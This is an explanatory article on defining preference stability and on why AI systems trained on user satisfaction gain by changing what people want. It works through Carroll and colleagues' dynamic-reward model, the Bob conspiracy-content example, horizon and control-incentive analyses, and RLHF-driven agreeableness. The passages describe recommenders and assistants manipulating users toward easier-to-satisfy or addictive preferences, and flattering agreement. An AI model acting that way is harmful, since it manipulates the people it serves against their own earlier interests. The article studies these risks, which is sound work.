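# Preference stability: definitions and their use in limiting AI influence on what people want

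## What preferences are, how they change, and what a definition of stability must specify

Preference stability is the degree to which a person's preferences stay the same over time or under influence. Economists have often simply assumed that preferences are stable. Whether they are has become a practical question because many people now use AI systems every day for recommendations, advice and conversation, and these systems can change what their users want. Anyone who wants to limit that influence, such as a regulator or a developer, needs to define when a preference counts as stable and when a change in it counts as caused by the system. Some researchers look at whether a preference persists, some at whether a system's side effects leave it unchanged, and some at how far the person's preferences differ from what they would have been without the system. Others give more weight to whether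 the person endorses the change or whether it came about in an acceptable way.

### Preferences as rankings

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, such as tea over coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective, comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to a person, so tea may be better for Ann's sleep even if Ann doesn't prefer it. It is comparative because it involves two items, so liking tea is not by itself a preference.

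Formal work usually adds the assumptions that preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Real people's preferences are often neither. A shopper who knows that she wants A out of five products has no need to rank the other four, and usually has not done so. If an assistant later leads her to prefer B to C, she has formed a new preference without reversing an old one. This still counts as preference change in the broad sense, which covers any difference between what a person prefers at one time and at a later time, whatever its cause.

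Nobody can observe a ranking directly. The most common substitute is what people choose, which economists call revealed preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone and dropping mental states from the theory, but most economists did not follow him. Recommender systems also rely mostly on chosen preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that platforms have largely given up user ratings because they predict behaviour less well. But people also choose out of habit, in a hurry or by mistake. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot determine both what a person wants and how rationally she pursues it. For example, the same clicks could come from a user who wants the videos and chooses well or from one who wants something else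 and chooses badly.

Stated preferences are the ones people report when asked. Respondents may not answer honestly, the wording affects their answers, and on one well-supported view the question partly creates the preference it was meant to record. Reflective preferences are the rankings a person would hold after due consideration, with full information, enough time and no pressure. Many fields treat these as the preferences that matter for a person's interests. But somebody has to choose the conditions, and as Franklin and colleagues point out, that choice already depends on what the person wants her preferences to be like. Some people feel that their real preferences come out when they are emotional, and would not accept a ranking they made when calm.

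The three rankings can differ within one person. A man might scroll through videos every night, tell his friends that he would rather read, and decide on reflection that an hour of scrolling is a fair rest after work. A system that leaves one of these rankings unchanged may still have shifted another.

### Four sources of apparent change

Some of what looks like change is noise in answering. Someone asked twice in one evening which of two similar flats they would rent may give different answers without having changed at all. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this for a more serious choice. Just over 400 people decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same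 comparison around 6 to 20% of the time, and more often where the two patients' advantages were harder to trade off. Keswani and colleagues do not attribute all of these changes to chance, because their frequency varied with how difficult each person found the case.

Machine learning has a standard way of allowing for noise, called Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out and criticise. The probability of a choice $c$ is

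$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the value the person can expect from the choice and $\beta$ is how reliably she acts on that value. With two options only the gap in value matters. If the gap is 1 and $\beta$ is 1, she picks the better option 73% of the time. Halve $\beta$ and the figure is 62%; at $\beta = 0$ she is tossing a coin. Two things follow. More noise pulls a share of choices towards 50% but, in this model, never past it. And a fall from 73% to 62% could equally come from a gap half as large with the noise unchanged, because the choices depend only on the product of the two. The model has limits of its own: people's errors are often systematic, as when the framing of an option sways them, and no single noise setting captures that.

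Mood and bodily state have a similar effect. Hunger changes what a shopper wants to buy, but the change goes away after a meal. Such preferences are passing, unlike lasting preferences, which persist across occasions.

New information can change what someone prefers without changing the goal behind the preference. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of a woman who prefers a brand of toothpaste with fluoride because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing it, she may well drop the brand, though she wants healthy teeth exactly as much as before. Beliefs can also affect preferences less directly. How much someone wants to win a trip to Florida depends on the weather they expect there, even though the weather doesn't affect their chance of winning. The encyclopedia's *Preference Logic* (2025) distinguishes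 extrinsic preferences, which a person can justify by outside reasons, from intrinsic preferences, which reflect only her own taste. The woman's preference for the fluoride brand is extrinsic because it rests on her belief about cavities.

Preferences can also drift gradually. Someone halves the sugar in their coffee and finds, some months later, that the old amount tastes sickly. They learned no new fact and didn't decide to like coffee less sweet. Ageing changes preferences in this way on a larger scale. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence that adolescents give more weight to novelty and peer approval, and that older people turn towards close relationships and emotional balance. Acting on a preference can also contribute to drift, because people tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain.

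Finally, a person may come to value something different. A man who has always put his career first has a child and turns down a promotion. He now gives the job less weight, though he has learned nothing new about it.

A change in basic preferences can be hard to distinguish from a response to new information. The philosopher Richard Brandt described a rich man who grew up poor and still dislikes luxury goods. If he dislikes them because he believes spending will ruin him, seeing his bank statement should end the dislike. But if the dislike has become a trait, it can persist even after he accepts that he can afford them. Some authors deny that basic preferences ever change and attribute every apparent case to beliefs and circumstances. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy text offers several replies. People remember such changes in themselves, most clearly when they fell in love,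 and ideas like self-restraint or refining one's taste make little sense if motives cannot change. These replies are persuasive, but they show only that basic preferences sometimes change and do not help much in deciding whether a given change is of that kind.

A record of choices does not show why a person's way of choosing changed. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues note that these participants may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them, and that the choices look the same in both cases.

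### How an AI system comes into it

A policy is the rule an AI system uses to choose its action in each situation. For example, part of a news app's policy might be to offer another political story on weekday mornings to a reader who has just finished one. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the system behaves as if it followed such rules, though nobody writes them down.

A reward function assigns numerical scores, called rewards, to outcomes. Developers train systems to maximize their total reward, and researchers also use reward functions to represent what a person prefers at a given time. For example, a function that gives a long article 2 and a short video 1 represents a preference for the article. The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward the system takes into account. With a horizon of one, the news app selects an item based only on how the reader will respond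 to it, while a horizon of a thousand also takes into account whether she will still be opening the app months later.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the three together in the usual way. The system looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action, $R$ is the reward function and $H$ is the horizon. The system adds up the reward it expects over the next $H$ steps. Because $R$ is fixed, the formula in effect describes a person whose preferences never change. Carroll and colleagues therefore write $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's state of mind at a given moment. The same event can then receive different scores under the person's earlier and later states of mind.

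In this notation, Carroll and colleagues let $\theta$ cover anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. A user's $\theta$ therefore changes when an assistant corrects their mistaken belief about fluoride, and also when it frightens them. The drawback is that a definition of stability based on $\theta$ alone counts both as change.

### What "stable" leaves open

A definition of preference stability must specify which preferences are stable, against which influences, over what period, and compared with what.

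Even in simple cases, a definition of stability must specify which preferences it covers. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request from her for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Her stated wish about dinner has changed, but she may still want to be healthy. Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. A system can change momentary wants for a long time before any change appears in the deeper layers. A test based only on clicks will find more change, or at least different change, than one based on questions about values.

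A definition of stability has to name the influences a preference should withstand, and by implication those that may change it, because people don't generally want preferences that withstand everything. A taste for salty food seems reasonable if it survives an advertising campaign for something else but changes after a worrying blood test. If it survived the blood test too, most people would call it stubborn.

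The period matters because the same preference can pass one test and fail another. The kidney study covered at most two weeks. In *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers returned to people who had written in 2023 how they would want an AI model to behave. They asked 530 of them whether the old answer still represented their preferences, and invited participants to edit it until it did. A two-week test mostly detects noise and mood. A test over years also detects drift and changes of value, but its results reflect everything else that happened to the person in between, so it is harder to attribute any one change to a particular AI system.

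Carroll and colleagues hold that anyone who claims a system influenced a person must say what the change is measured against. They measure it against the course the person's evaluations would have taken without the system. Such a reference course is a baseline, and the induced change is the part of a change that is due to the system, measured against that baseline. For example, a fifteen-year-old who has used a video app for a year might now care far more about her friends' opinions than she did at fourteen, but hardly more than she would have without the app. Comparing her with her earlier self is easier, because the course without the app never happened and somebody has to estimate it.

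A claim with all four parts might be that, over six months, this reader's stated preferences about news remained stable despite the app's ranking of stories, compared with those of similar readers who saw the stories in order of publication. The claim is clumsy but checkable. If any part is missing, two people can look at the same data, disagree about whether the reader's preferences were stable, and both be right.

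### Why vague rules fail

Taken literally, a ban on AI systems that change people's preferences would rule out nearly every system that people use for long, including a reading tutor whose pupils come to enjoy novels. Carroll and colleagues observe that influence may be the main purpose of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Institutions also shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to instil fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Kanwal and Tran conclude that influence on preferences is not bad in itself and that AI systems cannot avoid it.

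A ban on manipulation needs a test for what counts as manipulation if it is to be narrower than a ban on preference change in general. Franklin and colleagues distinguish manipulation from preference change in general and from permissible change. They cite Article 5 of the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, which prohibited subliminal techniques that "materially distort" a person's behaviour and so cause harm. This is more specific than a bare ban, but somebody would still have to establish what the person's undistorted behaviour would have been. Under a bare ban, a developer can call a feature personalisation and a critic can call it manipulation, and they have nothing to measure that would settle the disagreement. In practice, such a rule bans either nothing or whatever the enforcer dislikes.

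### An invented case: Mara

In an invented example, a reader named Mara initially picks a long article over a short video 70% of the time, and she does not want to read less. She then starts using an AI assistant. After three months, she picks the long article 40% of the time and says she is content, while similar people without the assistant pick it 60% of the time. She then loses access to the assistant. A month later, she picks the long article 55% of the time, and the similar people are still at 60%.

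## Why a system trained to satisfy people may gain by changing what they want

Developers often train AI systems on signs that users are satisfied, such as clicks, high ratings or continued use. A system can earn more of this reward by getting better at giving people what they want, or by changing people so that they want things that are easier to provide. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, with social media as his main example.

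The algorithms that pick posts for a feed typically aim to maximise clicks. They can do this by showing people what they already like, but Russell argued that making people more predictable works better over a longer period, because a system can nearly always find something that a predictable user will click on. In a later statement to the US Senate, he described recommender systems as gradually modifying people's preferences and personalities to make them more predictable consumers of content.

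A system can change what people want without intending to. Suppose a video app sometimes shows angry political clips, and people who watch several of them click more often over the following month. If training credits the app's earlier choices with later clicks, it will make the app show such clips more often. This can happen even if the app has no representation of anyone's politics and nobody at the company wants the result.

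The argument assumes that some action available to the system would change users in a way that raises later reward, and that training counts that later reward. Russell also claimed that people with extreme political views click more predictably. Even if that is false, a system could still gain in other ways, for instance by lowering a user's standards. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), including Russell, concluded more generally that training recommender systems over long horizons gives them a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

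The same thing can happen in conversation. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues continue the story of Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. Suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health worked better in training than reminding her to eat well. The assistant soothes her, and she goes back to fast food and ends up sincerely content, though the Alice who made the original request might have found this horrifying.

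### A model of a person who can change

The 2024 paper is also the source of the formal version of the argument. It starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP, which is the standard model of step-by-step decisions in machine learning. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and one fixed reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

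- $S$ is the set of states of the outside world, such as which articles are available today.
- $\Theta$ is the set of states of mind that the person may come to have. It includes only those that at least one policy could bring about.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the system.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the transition function. It gives the probability of each combination of next state and next state of mind, given the present ones and the system's action.
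- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind.

Unlike in an MDP, where the reward function is fixed, the system's actions in a DR-MDP can change $\theta$ and therefore how the person will score later events. Every reward function also remains available at every step, so the model can be used to evaluate how the person as she is today would score something that happens after she has changed.

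Carroll and colleagues argue that treating the person's state of mind as one more fact about the world, and keeping a single reward function that depends on it, only hides the choice involved. When a step changes someone's state of mind, the function still has to score that step, and on the most natural reading it uses the state of mind in which the step began. Using that state of mind is already a decision about whose view counts. They also prove that once somebody has settled how to score whole histories, an ordinary MDP can replace any DR-MDP, provided that its states record everything that has happened so far. The DR-MDP therefore doesn't make it possible to compute anything new, but it is useful because it shows the choice of scoring as a separate decision.

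### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, the outside situation never changes, a man named Bob has two possible states of mind, and a system has two possible actions. At each step, the system can either show Bob conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which leaves him in his original state of mind or returns him to it.

| Scored by | Showing conspiracy content | Doing nothing |
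|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −100 | +10 |
| Bob's changed preferences | +100 | −100 |

Each set of preferences applies to every step, whatever Bob's state of mind at the time. The original Bob doesn't want conspiracy content even if he later comes to crave it, so the best policy by his preferences is never to show it. By the changed Bob's preferences, the best policy is always to show it, even if he later loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by all the reward functions the person may come to have. A policy that was best by all of them would be the natural one to pick.

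The scores alone don't justify siding with the original Bob, though most people would. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues call the two cases mathematically identical, so the scores for being left alone apply to Bob as well. A rule based only on the scores therefore has to treat Bob and Diana alike, even though many people would side with the original Bob but the changed Diana.

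A developer still has to train the system on something. One natural choice is to score each step by the preferences that the person has at that step and add up the results. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective:

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

The system maximises the expected value of this sum. The only difference from the standard formula is that the subscripts of $R$ give the person's state of mind at each step. This seems respectful, because the person judges each moment as they live through it. Many recommender systems do something close to this when developers train them by reinforcement learning (trial and error on reward). In *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025), for example, the reward at each step is the user's reaction to the current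 recommendation, such as a like or dislike, and the system maximises the sum over time. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) uses clicks as the reward, even though its stated aim is long-term satisfaction.

Under real-time reward, the original Bob scores the first showing of conspiracy content and the changed Bob scores all the later ones. The running totals are:

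| Steps | Always showing conspiracy content | Always doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

Over $H$ steps, influence totals $100H - 200$ and doing nothing totals $10H$. Doing nothing therefore scores higher with a horizon of one or two steps. Influence scores higher from the third step onwards, and its lead grows by 90 with every further step. Two summary tables in the appendices put the switch earlier, but the third step follows from the scores and matches the paper's main text. If the original Bob objected more strongly and scored the first showing at −1,000, influence would still overtake doing nothing, but at the thirteenth step.

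A defender of real-time reward could accept all this and say that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, because one bad step leads to any number of good ones. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes two things that philosophers dispute: that a person's well-being is a sum over moments, and that the scores of the original and the changed Bob lie on the same scale. Someone might also object that if the original Bob truly minded the change, his −100 should grow with the number of steps at stake. But if he may raise his score to outweigh the changed Bob's, the changed Bob may do the same, and the two can keep raising their scores forever. These replies don't refute real-time reward, but they show that it depends on a comparison between two versions of a person, and that this comparison needs its own defence.

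Carroll and colleagues note that maximising real-time reward can go wrong even when all of a person's possible reward functions agree on the best policy. In an invented example, a demanding viewer gives good films 1 and bad films 0, while an easily pleased viewer gives good films 101 and bad films 100. Showing good films is the best policy by either scoring. But if sitting through one bad film turns the demanding viewer into the easily pleased one, a system that maximises real-time reward over two or more steps will show her a bad film first, because it scores 0 once and then 101 at every later step. This is a pure case of Russell's argument, because the viewer becomes easier to satisfy without changing how she ranks the films. A stability test that compared only rankings would therefore not detect the change.

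### How far the result generalises

Bob's case depends on numbers that Carroll and colleagues chose, but their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the same thing must happen. In the theorem, the person has only two possible reward functions and starts with the original one, and chance plays no part. Her reward function changes only if the system takes a certain influence action in a situation it can reach, and the change is permanent.

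The theorem compares two long-run averages of real-time reward per step. The first is the highest the system can get without ever changing her, and the second is what some policy can get once it has changed her. If the second is higher by any fixed amount, then with a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward will influence her, relative to the baseline without the system.

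The reason is the same as in Bob's case. The system gives up a limited amount of reward to change the person, and the gain continues for as long as the system keeps running. If it gives up 1,000 points and then earns an extra half point per step, it recovers the loss after about 2,000 steps. An app that shows someone 100 clips a day, with each clip counting as a step, reaches that number in about three weeks.

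The theorem does not strictly apply to Bob, because he returns to his original preferences whenever the system does nothing. The arithmetic still holds for him, because the best policy never lets him return to them.

Real people fit the theorem's condition even less well, because they have many more than two states of mind, recover from some influences, and react unpredictably. The condition is sufficient, so a system can gain by influencing people in other cases too, but the theorem does not show how often the condition holds. It also describes the best possible policy, which training may never find. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether current recommender systems have found harmful long-term strategies.

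### Why a shorter horizon helps only partly

In Bob's case, a horizon of one or two steps would remove the problem. Short horizons help because a system cannot learn in training a strategy that takes more steps than its horizon, such as slowly building up a habit. They also help when influence lowers reward before raising it, because the horizon may end before the system has made up the loss.

*MONA* (2025) presents a training method based on this idea. The agent optimises only the present step, and an overseer's approval supplies the foresight that the agent lacks. This limits the agent's control incentives. A system has a control incentive over something, such as a user's preferences, if it can raise its reward by influencing that thing. In a causal diagram, a path runs from the system's action through the user's preferences to the reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control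 incentives over all later states and rewards, whereas an agent trained with this method has them only over the state and rewards of the present step.

A system that looks only one step ahead can still influence users in ways that raise its immediate score. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but disillusions the user, so she responds less to everything afterwards. Suppose a trusting user gives an ordinary article 2 points and clickbait 3. After one piece of clickbait, she gives articles 1 and clickbait 0, and her trust never returns. This system shows the clickbait first and then articles, so it collects 12 points over ten steps, when showing only ordinary articles would have collected 20.

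A system with a horizon of ten collects 21 by showing nine articles and then clickbait at the last step, when it has no later clicks to lose. If it instead replans at every step and always looks at least two steps ahead, it never reaches a last step, so it never shows clickbait.

This is a reason to lengthen the horizon, and platforms have acted on it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait, and that the test succeeded. According to *RecoMind* (2025), which proposes a way to use reinforcement learning in very large recommender systems, training on immediate responses works well in the short term but can leave users with repetitive and narrow content.

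However, a longer horizon can also lead to the kind of influence that Bob suffered. In a recommender that Carroll and colleagues sketch, a longer horizon makes clickbait no longer worthwhile but also lets the system discover how to get users addicted. Influence can also become worthwhile as the horizon grows and then stop being worthwhile as it grows further. In another of their constructed cases, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step, while influence loses 10 on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is impossible with a horizon of one step and earns less than doing nothing with a horizon of two to five. It is the best policy from six to fifteen steps, and from sixteen onwards it again earns less than doing nothing.

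Chatbots have a close equivalent of clickbait. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and training rewards the kind they preferred. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, points out that these comparisons usually cover a single session. They favour replies that feel supportive in the moment, often because the chatbot agrees or accepts the user's framing, even when the user does worse in the long run. Counting later sessions too could reveal that harm. But if training rewards continued use in those sessions, the chatbot also gains by keeping people coming back, whether or not they enjoy it. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

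### Whose preferences training serves

A developer who uses the standard formula with a fixed $R$ and leaves out $\theta$ still implicitly chooses whose preferences count, because the scores come from people in some state of mind. Training on clicks gives real-time reward, because users click according to what they want at each moment. A reward model that she builds once and never updates represents what people wanted when she built it, and can lock in those preferences when they would otherwise have changed. In RLHF, people judge responses after reading them, when the responses may already have influenced what they want. Kanwal and Tran add that methods that learn from demonstrations favour the early preferences people reveal in them. These matches between training methods and the preferences they favour are approximate, and Carroll and colleagues say they depend on simplifying assumptions.

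Whether a system counts as successful can depend on which of a person's preferences, earlier or later, are used to judge it. Mara, the reader in the invented case, was content with the assistant after three months, although she was picking long articles far less often. A system rewarded for her contentment at that point has succeeded with her, even though it has failed by the preferences she started with.

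Discussing their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues ask which moral preferences an AI system should follow if people's preferences change. They think it depends on why the answers changed. Later answers deserve more weight if participants were working out what mattered to them, but earlier answers may be the better guide if participants had stopped considering all the information. A developer who has only the choices cannot tell which happened, and so cannot apply this advice.

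Kanwal and Tran extend the DR-MDP in a way that would help with some of these distinctions. They give beliefs a separate variable, which distinguishes correcting a user's mistake about fluoride from frightening her. They also separate the system's actions, which come from training, from how the product presents options and asks for input, which designers decide. Finally, they limit the policies that a system may use. One limit keeps the total conflict between a person's momentary wants and her deeper values below a set tolerance. Another requires that she not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she has at the end. Kanwal and Tran offer this as a sketch, and somebody would still have to set the tolerance. The second limit also relies on preferences that the system may have produced, and the changed Bob would approve of everything that happened to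 him.

A developer who openly decides to serve people's present preferences may still end up with an assistant that serves their old ones. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of simulated conversation with users whose preferences shift after events in their lives. All 25 picked the user's old preference more often than if their errors had been random, including when the user had expressed it shortly before the test. Memory and retrieval tools did not solve the problem, because the conversations mentioned the event but never stated the new preference.

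## Stability as persistence over time, and the problem of telling lasting preferences from passing ones

On the simplest account, a preference is stable if the person gives the same answer when someone asks again later. If a reader prefers long articles to short videos in March and still does in June, her preference was stable over those three months.

Much of this account's appeal is practical, since applying it takes only two answers and their dates. Nobody has to estimate what the reader would have preferred without the app, or find out whether she approves of her own taste. People who disagree about those questions can still agree on whether her June answer matches her March one. The account also separates lasting preferences from passing ones in most everyday cases, because hunger or a bad mood has usually passed by the time the person is asked again.

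Anyone who asks about a preference now and acts on it later assumes that it will last. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, point out that researchers who build AI systems from people's moral judgments almost always survey each person only once. The paper describes a hypothetical doctor who says one day that hospitals should share resources equally and the next day that resources should go wherever they treat the most patients, though nothing relevant has changed. Nobody could then say which policy she prefers, or whether she prefers either.

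### Whether tastes change at all

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that tastes practically always persist. They proposed treating tastes as fixed over time and similar in everyone, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes.

They could do this because they used a very broad notion of price. In their theory, people do not ultimately want the goods they buy. They want things like the enjoyment of music, which they produce for themselves from goods, time and skill:

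$$U = U(Z_1, \ldots, Z_m), \qquad Z_i = f_i(X_i, t_i, S, Y_i)$$

Here $U$ is a person's satisfaction and each $Z_i$ is something they ultimately want. The person produces each $Z_i$ from goods $X_i$, time $t_i$, skills and knowledge $S$, and other inputs $Y_i$. The function $U$ never changes, but the amount of $Z_i$ a person gets from an hour or a dollar can change. The cost of producing one more unit of $Z_i$ is called its shadow price because $Z_i$ is not sold in a market.

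People can consume more of something without acquiring a new taste for it. For example, someone who listens to a lot of music learns to hear more in it. Each hour then yields more enjoyment, so they seek more of that enjoyment. Stigler and Becker call the acquired skill "consumption capital". Heroin has the opposite effect, because past use reduces the euphoria that each dose yields. If the user wants nearly as much euphoria even when it takes more heroin to produce, he takes more heroin and still gets less euphoria.

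Stigler and Becker treat advertising in the same way. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertising creates wants. They replied that it changes people's beliefs about how much a product will give them of something they already want. Suppose a necklace costs $100 and a buyer believes it will bring her two units of prestige, so that each unit costs $50. If an advertisement convinces her that it will bring four, the price per unit falls to $25, and she may buy the necklace even though her taste for prestige hasn't changed. The analysis is the same whether the new belief is true or false.

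Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove directly that basic tastes are stable, but they defend the assumption as useful. It makes economists look for the cause of a change in behaviour, when they would otherwise tend to attribute it to a change in taste and stop there. The assumption is sensible for economists but of little use for limiting AI influence, because it means a rule against changing tastes could never apply. Even an AI system that deceived a user about a product would, by assumption, have left her tastes intact. The rule would have to protect her beliefs and habits instead, and whoever writes it would need to know whether those persist.

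Their account of habit also shows a weakness of any test that relies on choices. Deciding afresh takes time and effort, so a shopper who would gain little by comparing prices again keeps returning to the same shop. Her choices persist because she has not reconsidered them, and they may be weak evidence of what she would prefer if she did.

### Whether there is a preference to persist

Research in psychology raises the opposite doubt. In *The Construction of Preference*, Paul Slovic (1995) reviewed evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) made the same case from three decades of research in a book of the same title.

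The main evidence is a pattern called preference reversal. In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

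The safer bet and the riskier one are both worth 9 chips on average. Participants first chose between them and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, while people choosing between bets give more weight to the chance of winning.

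The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments showing preference reversals were flawed. They ran their own, using real incentives and taking thirteen possible objections into account, but the reversals remained. Later researchers eliminated them only in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

A reversal differs from noise because it goes in a predictable direction. Every week for a year, someone could choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Repeating either question would show perfect stability, although the two sets of answers imply opposite rankings. The difference between methods can be very large. When Slovic and two colleagues asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a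 missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen that programme. Anyone claiming that a preference persisted therefore has to state how it was measured. If an app replaces star ratings with a choice between two items, its records may show a change in taste that never happened.

People can still have settled preferences. Slovic applies the idea of constructed preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, homes and surgical treatments. A woman who has drunk tea every morning for twenty years probably doesn't construct her preference for it anew each day.

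A defender of persistence can also answer that constructed preferences tend to fade, so a later test will filter them out. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, tested this with 28 students. The students rated features of a job, such as a private office or a short commute, then chose between two offers, one with better pay and holidays and the other with a better office and commute. At the point of decision, their ratings had moved in favour of the offer they chose. A week later, the ratings no longer differed significantly from the initial ones. In a second experiment, with 82 students, such shifts faded within 15 minutes.

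With only 28 people, though, part of a shift could persist without being statistically significant. The students had also rated how much each aspect of a job mattered, on a scale from 0 to 8. For the aspects on which their chosen offer was worse, the average fell from 5.7 to 4.57 at the decision and had recovered only to 4.75 a week later. So waiting removes some of the shift that the question caused, but perhaps not all of it.

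### Separating drift from noise

Even if everyone agrees on the question, a different answer on a later date may reflect noise rather than drift. A simple model makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose that a reader makes 25 choices each week between a long article and a short video, and a researcher records the share of long articles, $y_t$. This share consists of an underlying preference $p_t$ and noise $e_t$, and the preference moves by a small random step $d_t$ each week:

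$$y_t = p_t + e_t, \qquad p_t = p_{t-1} + d_t$$

The steps and the noise both average zero. Their variances, which measure how widely they spread around that average, are $\sigma_d^2$ for drift and $\sigma_e^2$ for noise. The difference between two recorded shares $k$ weeks apart is

$$y_{t+k} - y_t = (d_{t+1} + \cdots + d_{t+k}) + e_{t+k} - e_t$$

When quantities are independent, the variance of their sum or difference is the sum of their variances. Therefore

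$$\mathrm{Var}(y_{t+k} - y_t) = k\sigma_d^2 + 2\sigma_e^2$$

The noise counts twice because both observations contain it, and it doesn't grow with the interval. The drift does.

Suppose drift adds a variance of 0.001 per week and each measurement has a noise variance of 0.01, which is realistic because chance alone produces about that much noise in 25 choices by someone whose true share is near one half. The difference between two measurements then has a variance of 0.001 + 0.020 = 0.021 after one week and 0.010 + 0.020 = 0.030 after ten. Its typical size, the square root of the variance, is about 0.14 after one week and 0.17 after ten. Noise accounts for 95% of the variance at one week, and drift does not contribute as much as noise until week 20.

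A researcher who has only the one-week figure of 0.021 cannot recover the two variances, because many combinations produce it:

| Explanation | Drift variance | Noise variance | Difference after 1 week | Difference after 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little drift and much noise | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Drift only | 0.021 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.210 |
| Noise only | 0 | 0.0105 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

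The last two columns give the variance of the difference. All three explanations fit the first retest exactly, but they predict very different results after ten weeks. A second interval therefore settles the matter. Subtracting the variance at one week from the variance at ten removes the noise and leaves nine weeks of drift:

$$\sigma_d^2 = \frac{0.030 - 0.021}{10 - 1} = 0.001, \qquad \sigma_e^2 = \frac{0.021 - 0.001}{2} = 0.01$$

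Three measurements are enough for this, for instance in weeks 0, 1 and 10. They also give a third interval, the nine weeks from week 1 to week 10, for which the model predicts a variance of 0.029. If the measured variance is very different, the model is wrong.

The sociologist David Heise published a related method in 1969. R Documentation's *heise* describes software that applies it, using three rounds of data to estimate the reliability of answers separately from the stability of what they measure. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* reports that estimates from this family of methods can be very imprecise, and that even a small departure from the assumed process of change can bias them badly.

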